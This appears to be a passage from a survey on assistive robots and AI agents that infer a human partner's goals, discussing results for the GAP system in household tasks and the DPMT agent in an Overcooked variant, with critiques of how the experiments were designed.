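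This is distribution shift caused by the robot itself, and it can compound just as a clone's errors do. Patel and Chernova analyse a robot whose error rate rises by a fixed amount after every error. If the rate starts at 5% per step and rises by 5 percentage points each time, the first error takes 1/0.05 = 20 steps on average, the next 1/0.10 = 10, and so on. After 19 errors, or about 71 steps on average, the robot makes a mistake at every step. The calculation assumes that the rate never falls, although in practice users put objects back and designers retrain robots.

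The next table gives the net percentage of the user's actions that each robot saved. A negative number means that it created extra work.

| Robot | Scripted user | Adaptive user |
|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 16.6 | 2.1 |
| STREAK | 20.3 | −159.9 |
| gpt-4o-mini alone | 19.5 | −174.5 |
| GAP | 30.8 | 17.7 |
| Robot that knows the user's next moves | 51.3 | 44.4 |

The most relevant comparison is between GAP and gpt-4o-mini alone, because both use the same language model. On its own, the model received up to 14 days of activity and predicted the user's next moves directly. This nearly tripled the number of actions the adaptive user had to take. Within GAP, the model only proposed and labelled goals, and the robot saved both users work.

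The two columns differ partly because of the measure. The scripted user never undoes a move, so the savings in that column cannot be negative. The robot's mistakes show up in a separate figure, the share of actions the user had to change because an object was in the wrong place. With the scripted user, this share was 25% for the language model alone and 10% for GAP.

Inferring goals may not explain all of GAP's advantage. GAP also has a rule against immediately repeating a move that the user has rejected, and Patel and Chernova describe no such rule for the language model alone. Without one, the robot and user could keep reversing each other's moves, which could produce a figure like −174.5% even if the robot's first guess was reasonable. Testing the language model with the same rule would show how much inferring goals contributes.

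The results also come from one small 2024 language model, which proposed GAP's goals, acted as the lone robot and simulated the adaptive user. A current model might predict routines much better by itself. That could reduce the benefit of inferring goals, but the model could also propose better goals.

Real people might change their goals as well as their actions. Patel and Chernova give the example of a busy person who always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If the robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person might have time to make an omelette instead. They prove that a robot that plans around the old goals can do no better than one that anticipates the change, and will sometimes do worse. But their simulated users kept to the recorded goals, apart from occasionally starting one early, so the simulations did not test GAP on this problem.

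GAP is probably better able than SLaTe-PRO or STREAK to help with goals the user has not yet started, because it predicts those goals explicitly. Moves towards these goals made up 33% of its actions with the scripted user and 25% with the adaptive one. They were correct less often than moves towards a goal already under way (64% versus 80% with the scripted user).

### Language models that describe the partner

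A language model can also predict what a partner will do without a list of goals to choose from. *DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does this in a version of Overcooked with several recipes, in which food burns if the cooks leave it too long. From a description of the partner's recent behaviour, GPT-4o first infers what the partner knows about the ingredients, orders and tools. It then infers what style of cooking they prefer, such as completing a whole order alone or only preparing ingredients, and finally what they intend to do next.

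GPT-4o is too slow to control a cook in real time. A smaller model, such as a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, therefore assigns a probability to each available task, such as cooking a particular soup, and picks the most likely one. It uses GPT-4o's latest description of the partner while GPT-4o writes the next one.

Li and colleagues tested the system five times in each of three kitchens, with a human player who followed a fixed strategy. The table gives average scores. HLAgent is an earlier language-model agent, which they used without its ability to receive commands from the player.

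| Agent | Ring | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner descriptions from GPT-4o | 121 | 101 | 104 |
| Partner descriptions from Qwen-72B | 100 | 95 | 105 |
| No partner descriptions | 44 | 23 | 9 |
| HLAgent | 99 | 60 | 87 |

Without the descriptions, the agent repeated tasks, blocked the player's way and let food burn. Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of reasoning about the partner. However, removing the descriptions also removes the larger model, leaving only the small model to run the kitchen. HLAgent's much higher scores suggest that the small model had problems beyond understanding its partner. Testing an agent in which GPT-4o reasoned about the food but not about the person would separate the two explanations.

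These descriptions can include details that a reward function leaves out, such as a player's ignorance of the recipe. Some of their content comes from the designers, who supplied examples and a list of cooking styles based on experiments with people. Unlike in a theory-of-mind model, no calculation connects the description to the predicted action. The language model may use its general knowledge to connect the two, or it may describe a partner who wants soup and then predict a move that no such partner would make. The model has few chances to make this error with a player who keeps to one strategy, because the same description stays correct for the whole game.
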